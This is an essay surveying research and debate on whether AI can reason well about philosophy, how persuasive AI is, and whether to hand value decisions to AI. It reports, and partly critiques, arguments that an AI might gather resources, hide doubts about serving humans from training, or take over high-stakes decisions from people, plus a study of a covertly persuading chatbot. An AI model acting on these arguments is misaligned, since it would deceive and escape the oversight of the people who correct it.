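Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested a more active skill. One copy of a model repeatedly attacked a definition with counterexamples, and another copy repaired the definition after each attack. The 20 concepts included friend, game and lying. Five people with philosophical training judged 60 of the counterexamples from Claude Opus 4.5 and accepted 32 per cent on average. Claude Opus 4.5, as a judge, accepted 60 per cent. For example, it agreed that children's make-believe without fixed rules refutes a definition of "game", and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists in support.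 Four of the five humans said that make-believe without rules isn't a game.

In a longer run of 50 rounds that mixed three companies' models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. By Claude's own ratings, the definitions' accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Claude accepted fell from 48 to 9 per cent, so most of the later repairs probably addressed faults that didn't exist. A reader who saw only the final definition might mistake its length and qualifications for rigour.

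The human judges didn't agree very well either. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of them scored between 0.10 and 0.38, while Claude scored 0.42 against their majority verdict. By that measure, Claude's judgments were no more unusual than a typical philosopher's. But its errors were mostly of one kind, since in 96 of the 108 cases where Claude and a human disagreed, Claude had accepted a counterexample that the human rejected.

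That lean is a problem for a plan that Bentham's Bulldog calls an escalating ladder. People can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers would grade AIs until the AIs were somewhat better than the humans. Each generation of AIs would then grade the next. If each generation is too generous in the same direction, its successors will learn to produce what it wrongly accepts, and by then the humans may no longer be able to see the mistake. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought also doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

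In *ArgBench* (2026), which brings together 46 existing tasks on argumentation, models had the most trouble judging the quality of arguments. They did best at this when told to write out their steps. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand theories about the nature of law and can apply them to legal reasoning, but a model could do both without being able to tell which theory is right.

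Developers have since replaced the models that Cooper and Drucker tested, and current ones may score much higher. But a test that uses human verdicts as its answer key can't detect a mistake that the humans also make, and it would penalize a model for avoiding that mistake.

### How easily AI changes people's minds

Bad arguments matter more if AI is good at getting people to accept them. The evidence on this comes from politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral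 topic. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by about 4 points, and matched it only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed, compared with about 12 under the limits.

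The listeners were poor judges of those claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The changes in political opinion also faded, with AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

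All of these people had agreed to talk with someone trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

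The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, that would have meant a shift of about 1 percentage point for the covert version, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 21 points for the open one. The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the argument. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants still rated the covert version as slightly more biased and said they were less inclined to keep using it.

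This is reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into conversations about other things, but much less so about the case that worries Dai most, in which people ask an AI for help with a hard philosophical question. They would be choosing a long conversation on the subject, and the AI wouldn't need to hide that it was arguing for something, which makes this case much closer to the open conversation.

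But neither study measured philosophical error. A person who changes their mind about basic income hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found also depends on large numbers of factual claims, and an argument about personal identity or the value of future people may contain hardly any. AI might be less persuasive on such questions, or people might be easier to persuade because they have fewer facts to rely on. Nobody in these experiments had months to think, or colleagues to point out mistakes, as philosophers do.

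Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot starts giving more political answers to the same prompts. This would catch a company that secretly changed its chatbot's instructions, but not a philosophical mistake the chatbot had made from the start, especially if the auditors made it too.

### When training favours one answer

The cases so far involve an AI that reasons badly or argues too well. In December 2025 Dai described a third possibility, in which efforts to make an AI safe also distort its philosophy. He starts from metaethics, where every proposed account of the nature of values rests on flawed or inconclusive arguments. He infers that a competent reasoner today, human or AI, should be uncertain about what values are.

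Some accounts that remain possible imply that an AI shouldn't always serve humans. If there are objective moral truths, an AI should presumably follow them when they conflict with what people want, which could happen often if people are bad at philosophy. If an agent's real values are instead the ones it would reach after ideal reflection, the AI's might differ from ours. An AI that gives either view some probability can't be certain that aligning itself with humans is right. Dai thinks such an AI should gather generally useful resources and avoid moral catastrophes until it knows more, as he would advise an uncertain human to do.

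Wei Dai assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs affect its behaviour now and will for the foreseeable future. Training an AI to be more devoted to humans would then tend to penalise reasoning that leads it to doubt whether it should serve them. The AI might come to deny that there are any objective moral truths, since that view is the easiest to combine with certainty about serving people. It might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. Corrigibility creates a similar conflict, because an AI that was better at philosophy than its overseers would often have to accept corrections that were wrong.

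If Dai is right, people could ask an AI whether morality is objective and get a calm, well-argued "no" that the AI had reached because training penalized "yes". They couldn't tell this from the text of the answer.

The weakest step in Dai's argument is from uncertainty about metaethics to independence from humans. People who have no settled view of metaethics keep their promises and do their jobs, and an AI that doubted its own moral judgement could treat that doubt as a reason to leave humans in charge. Dai's conclusion is strongest against training that demands complete certainty, which developers don't have to demand. There is also a small piece of evidence against his view. Cooper and colleagues had worried that safety training, or training to please users, might make models worse at questioning accepted ideas, but they found that the models' ranking followed their general ability. They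 didn't test how models reason about whether to obey people, though, which is where Dai expects the distortion.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether one system has to do everything. Some AIs could do philosophical research without seeing themselves as agents whose conduct was at stake. Others could use the results to plan on behalf of people and institutions, and simpler tools could follow instructions without any claim to philosophical competence. The commenter wasn't sure whether the conflict Dai described would remain if the work were divided this way.

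Separation would make an AI's philosophical conclusions less likely to change how it behaves, so developers would have less reason to train away inconvenient ones. But people would still have to decide whether to believe the research. If the research system concluded that humans should not be in charge, its readers would have to work out whether the argument was good or was persuasive but wrong.

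## Whether to let AI settle questions of strategy and value

People who had to judge such an argument might want help from an AI that does what they ask and has no conclusions of its own to promote. Under the most attractive plan for delegation, developers build this kind of corrigible AI without first having to finish philosophy. The people responsible for it then use it to work on ethics, consciousness and whatever else they need to understand, and they correct it if it goes wrong.

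### Corrigible AI first

Rohin Shah defended this plan in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Dai had argued that a corrigible AI could corrupt the values of the people it answers to, and Shah asked why the same problem wouldn't defeat most of the other approaches. Dai thought an AI that understood metaphilosophy, or that consulted idealised versions of its users, might eventually undo the corruption. Shah replied that the users and a corrigible AI could develop those remedies together, since any progress humans could make on them now should be easier with the AI's help.

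This argument is hard to dismiss because it assumes only that people with a capable assistant will do better than people without one, not that philosophy is easy or that AI will be especially good at it. Dai doubted even that, because he expected AI to help little with metaphilosophy unless humans had already made progress on it. Shah said that whether corrigible AI could help with hard philosophical problems was "definitely a crux" for him.

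Dai then argued that the obvious way to speed up philosophy, training a model on human philosophical work, was riskier than leaving the work to humans. He thought that unless someone found a better way, people would have to accept either that risk or a widening gap between technology and philosophy. Shah agreed that this method wouldn't work, but he remained optimistic. He suggested that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than new technology had led people astray. He then pointed out a flaw in this evidence, since people who had inherited corrupted values wouldn't see them as corrupt. He had planned to say in his newsletter that he was most optimistic about corrigibility, but he removed the line because he had no good argument for it.

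Dai also wanted work on the remedies to start early. He thought that if people's values went wrong before an AI could repair them, they would probably stay wrong.

A philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety told Dai that the assistant might lay out every view on a question, the serious objections to each, the replies, and the objections to those replies. Human philosophers spend whole careers working through a small part of this, and they make too many mistakes for their successors to rely on the results. Dai answered that the number of arguments grows exponentially. If every argument had three serious replies, the tenth round alone would contain 59,049 (3¹⁰). Somebody has to judge which arguments deserve attention, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. When decisions are urgent, many people would be tempted to skip the arguments and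 ask the AI for the answer.

Today's language models can already draw parts of such a map, but people still disagree about whether AI has the judgement needed to get from the map to a conclusion.

### Which mistakes are permanent

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks people can leave most philosophical questions open while they build advanced AI. In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he uses "human-like" to mean the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids "correct" because some questions may have no objectively right answer. For instance, there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, but people could still care that an AI extends them in a human way.

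Carlsmith splits the task into capability and disposition. He worries less about capability, because an AI that is better than humans at everything is by definition better at human-like philosophy. Getting the AI to use that ability is harder. Forecasters can practise on short-range predictions, but ethical reasoning never gets empirical feedback. If human ways of reasoning about ethics are specific to humans, an AI may not pick them up just by learning to reason well about everything else.

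Dai's disagreement is about an earlier stage. In a comment under the essay, he asks what happens if AIs become more competent than humans in most areas while their philosophy lags behind or is distorted. Carlsmith's definition gives no reassurance about these AIs, because they aren't better than humans at everything. Dai thinks that by then it would be too late to stop the transition to a world run largely by AI.

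Carlsmith's main reassurance is that people can recover from most philosophical mistakes. They often get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a remark was dishonest to whether a fetus is a person, without causing a catastrophe. People can also recognise the AI behaviour most likely to cause an irreversible disaster, such as killing everyone or escaping from its developers, as bad without sophisticated philosophy. So he would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to work out how to handle the subtler questions. People would have to take the next few steps well, but they wouldn't have to work out all the later ones in advance.

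He makes an exception for manipulation. He thinks systematic manipulation of humans by AIs could be an existential catastrophe, and that philosophers poorly understand what counts as manipulation. Direct brainwashing obviously does, but emotional rhetoric is less clear. An advanced AI would soon be able to predict how people would react to what it told them, far better than parents can with their children. It often couldn't ask people what they would count as manipulation, because the case might be too complicated to explain, there might not be time, or, as Dai had argued in 2019, the way it asked might determine the answer. People also can't put this problem off until AI can help, because the researchers would be talking to AIs that were already able to manipulate them.

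Carlsmith concedes a lot to Dai with this exception. People must notice a mistake to recover from it, and those under skilful manipulation might not notice any of their mistakes, including ones unrelated to the manipulation. Carlsmith also accepts that early decisions about space colonisation or global governance could lock in a wrong answer.

He suggests that researchers collect real-life examples of people applying a concept to a new case, have experts grade AIs' reasoning, and study what AIs do when they reflect on their own values in a contained setting. Dai doubts that these tools are enough. Human grading is slow and expensive, and he doesn't think it is safe against an AI that is superhumanly good at finding whatever the graders will accept. He also asks whose philosophy "human-like" refers to, since philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. Developers could impose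 their own tradition on everyone else without consent, or have AIs reproduce the whole range of human traditions, mistakes included, but he finds neither option acceptable.

Dai later added that there is a narrow path from this situation to a pause, in which the AIs might realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand what that implies for strategy. He counts this as a form of strategic competence, the ability to plan well over long horizons, which includes knowing when not to act on an uncertain view. He expects AIs to be strategically incompetent by default too, but thinks this may be somewhat easier to fix than philosophical incompetence.

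That seems plausible. A developer could check whether rewording a question changes a model's moral conclusions, without knowing which conclusion is right, and could train the model to take the result into account. But people would still have to listen to the model. An AI company whose model advised it to stop building AI would have a strong commercial reason to treat the advice as a fault and train the model to stop giving it.

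### The case for handing over

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wants to delegate far more. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided they think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to. He expects such AIs to be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle decisions that humans would have no time to think through.

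He compares three futures. In the best, people and AIs use the universe's resources according to the right values. In the second, they follow a compromise among reasonable moral theories. In the third, which he expects if humans keep control, no particular values guide them. He guesses that the compromise is worth less than 10 per cent of the best future, and the unguided future less than 10 per cent of the compromise, or below 1 per cent of the best.

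Adelstein doesn't think good advice from AI would be enough to close the gap. He says that people who decide eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and that people would probably ignore an AI that told humanity to take the suffering of wild animals much more seriously. He compares giving humans a veto over a wiser AI to giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

He does set conditions for a handover. There should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and they should have stable preferences and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. They should also be very good at philosophy, which developers could test by asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans. An early handover should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. Humans could also keep the solar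 system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

The chess comparison leaves out the difficulty of verifying skill at philosophy. Anyone can see that Carlsen beats amateurs because chess games have winners, but people have no such record for moral philosophy. Adelstein considers how anyone would know whether an AI had found something objectively valuable or merely something it approved of. He suggests asking the AI, but his answer depends on people first having some assurance that it is good at philosophy. In the sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he concedes that designing a reliable way to get such answers might itself require an ability to answer questions whose answers nobody can verify. He still thinks AIs that fell short would probably be closer to the right answers than humans are.

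Fin Moorhouse, who doubted the plan to have AIs grade their successors, interviewed Adelstein for Forethought. They discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, and how selecting against moral conclusions that humans find weird could lock in something mediocre. If graders reject strange conclusions, they may train the AI to share human blind spots, but accepting them means losing one of the few warnings that its reasoning has gone wrong.

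Dai has at least as low an opinion of human moral judgement as Adelstein does. They differ mostly in what they compare AI with. Adelstein compares it with people making enormous decisions soon, during rapid technological change, and doubts that humans will improve enough "before the future is set in stone". Dai wants to give people much more time.

### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, but he felt bad when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do that, and he couldn't explain why. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives the explanation that later occurred to him. Some safety problems are legible, which means that company leaders and policymakers can understand them and are unlikely to allow an AI's release until someone solves them. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand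 or in a common blind spot, so leaders may allow a release anyway.

Solving a legible problem can therefore do harm. Suppose a company refuses to release a model that lies to its users, but has never considered whether the model reasons badly about ethics. If researchers fix the lying a year early, the company may release the model a year early, and everyone has a year less to notice the bad ethical reasoning. Dai argues that making the second problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, because the company would then delay the release.

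Dai anticipates that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, would object that work on a legible problem, such as aligning current models, may build the knowledge researchers need for a less legible one, such as aligning models much smarter than their overseers. Dai would question how strong this dependence is and ask Christiano to look for even less legible problems. One commenter distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. Dai thought the same objection would excuse work that makes AI more powerful, since that work also causes harm partly because other people decide to release unsafe systems.

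Another commenter doubted that leaders would wait for legible problems to be solved, because competition would push them to go ahead even if someone showed them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the commenter is right, both halves of Dai's argument are weaker, since solving legible problems wouldn't bring the release forward and making other problems legible wouldn't delay it.

In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai then listed the problems he had tried to explain over the years, and found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about getting all of them across. He hoped that future AI advisers might understand them, but many are philosophical, so the advisers would need the philosophical competence he doubts AI will have. An alternative is to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see, and that acting only on the ones they can see is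 very risky. A commenter on the post had lost faith in persuading decision-makers of anything, and argued that markets and governments will adopt only the safety research that serves them.

The general warning has another weakness, which is that there may always be problems nobody has noticed, so a company can't use the warning alone to decide when to go ahead.

### Repairing people first

Dai also lists a reason why a short pause might achieve surprisingly little. If the future can go wrong in many separate ways, people have to prevent nearly all of them. If ten independent problems each have a 50 per cent chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all ten is about 0.1 per cent. A pause that raised each chance to 75 per cent would raise the overall chance to only about 6 per cent. A longer pause that raised each to 90 per cent would raise it to about 35 per cent, so most of the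 benefit would come from the later part of the pause.

*The Long (Self-)Correction*, which Dai posted in July 2026, tries to explain the purpose of a long pause. He lists eight human flaws that he thinks would be hard to fix even with AI assistance or greater intelligence. They include that humans have no workable moral theory, and that they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy but don't realise it despite overwhelming evidence. His examples are the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the early Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which in his view tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own competence for granted.

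He also thinks that morality in practice is partly a status game, in which people in most places get no credit for careful thought. Power and status strongly motivate people, yet almost nobody discusses this when planning for the long-term future. In his view, flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophies such as dialectical materialism easily lead people astray. People don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to repair many of their other flaws, even in principle. Because they underestimate how closely these problems are connected, they keep proposing partial solutions, such as building an AI that is merely corrigible or having the right people win the AI race.

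His main reason for hope is that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long time. He thinks that if people preserve the conditions for this progress, and give no person or machine the power to derail it permanently, perhaps it will continue until humanity can justify reshaping the universe.

One commenter found the progress less mysterious, arguing that rich people no longer need slaves because they have machines, and that public figures behave better because they are on camera. The commenter took the treatment of animals as evidence that people themselves had changed little. If this is right, more time wouldn't necessarily make anyone wiser. A second commenter thought some of the flaws might be useful, since the desire for status motivates people and deference holds institutions together, and saw poor coordination as the real obstacle. Dai mentions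 coordination only in passing, as one of the flaws he left off the list, but humanity would need a great deal of it just to begin a Long Self-Correction.

Someone else asked how we would know when humans are safe, and suspected that the answer was "never". Dai's post gives no test for this, so anyone who wants to end the process early can say that humans are ready, though by Dai's own account they would be poor judges of that.

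### Whether security can come first

Toby Ord, the philosopher whose book *The Precipice* describes the long reflection, told Dai that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He had always thought of the reflection as continuing the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society had improved human morality over thousands of years. He thought Dai's list showed how people would have to change along the way. Ord would also include scientific knowledge about what humanity could achieve and at what cost. He wasn't fully convinced, and said he didn't quite know how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement.

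They agree that this should happen before anyone builds superintelligent AI. In Ord's version, people would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, and would take each one if they could show that its risk was low or unavoidable. Meanwhile they could develop safer, narrower tools like Wikipedia and theorem provers. He thinks the process should ideally take thousands of years, and calculates that humanity has at most millions of years before it loses an appreciable fraction of the future to delay. AI might not shorten the process much. In *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026), Stefan Torges argues that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming".

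Ord and Dai disagree about what should come first. In *The Precipice*, Ord says that humanity should first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of permanently ruining its future is low, and then reflect. Dai thinks security is possible only once the Self-Correction is largely finished, because even with every outside danger gone, humans could still reason their way into a mistake they couldn't undo, or end the process early out of overconfidence. Either would itself be an existential catastrophe.

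Ord allowed that such traps might exist but still thought people should deal with the immediate dangers and build good defences before settling down to think. He expects the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He is also wary of giving the process a formal structure, and points out that philosophy made progress for three thousand years without one.

This record supports Ord's optimism about progress better than his optimism about traps. For almost all of those three thousand years, nobody had the technology to make a mistake permanent for everyone, so bad ideas could spread and still die out. The two are closer on the practical question than they sound. Whoever is right about the order, the current dangers include the race to build superintelligence, and both would delay building it.

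### Too broad to work on

Dai's critics also object to how much he asks for. One argued that he frames the problem too generally for anyone to make progress on it, and that people might then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with major downsides, such as an AI pause, without showing why the problem is so important. This critic thought philosophy and politics together could secure perhaps 80 or 90 per cent of the future's value far more easily than all of it, because groups with different values can make deals. A second participant replied that somebody should still work on the possibility that everyone else has the wrong approach, and that narrowing the problem too early would lead researchers back to the strategies they were trying to replace.

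Deals could help, because people who will never agree about ethics can still divide resources. But each side has to know what it wants, and a group that is wrong about consciousness could bargain skilfully for the wrong thing.

The philosopher who imagined a map of arguments argued to Dai in more detail that philosophical questions are intractable. Understanding just one of his questions takes at least ten papers, probably many more, and answering it would probably take a book. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics and metaethics, and persuaded very few of his colleagues. In population ethics, which concerns how to compare futures with different numbers of people, proofs show that every possible theory has some unattractive implication.

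Dai has since moved somewhat towards this view. He no longer necessarily wants philosophers to work on the problems directly, and would rather they first made the problems legible to AI researchers, leaders and the public. Another participant thought the philosopher had drawn the wrong conclusion, since problems this hard are a reason to slow AI down. The philosopher would agree if solving them before advanced AI arrived would greatly improve the future, but was more optimistic than Dai about waiting for smart AIs to help.
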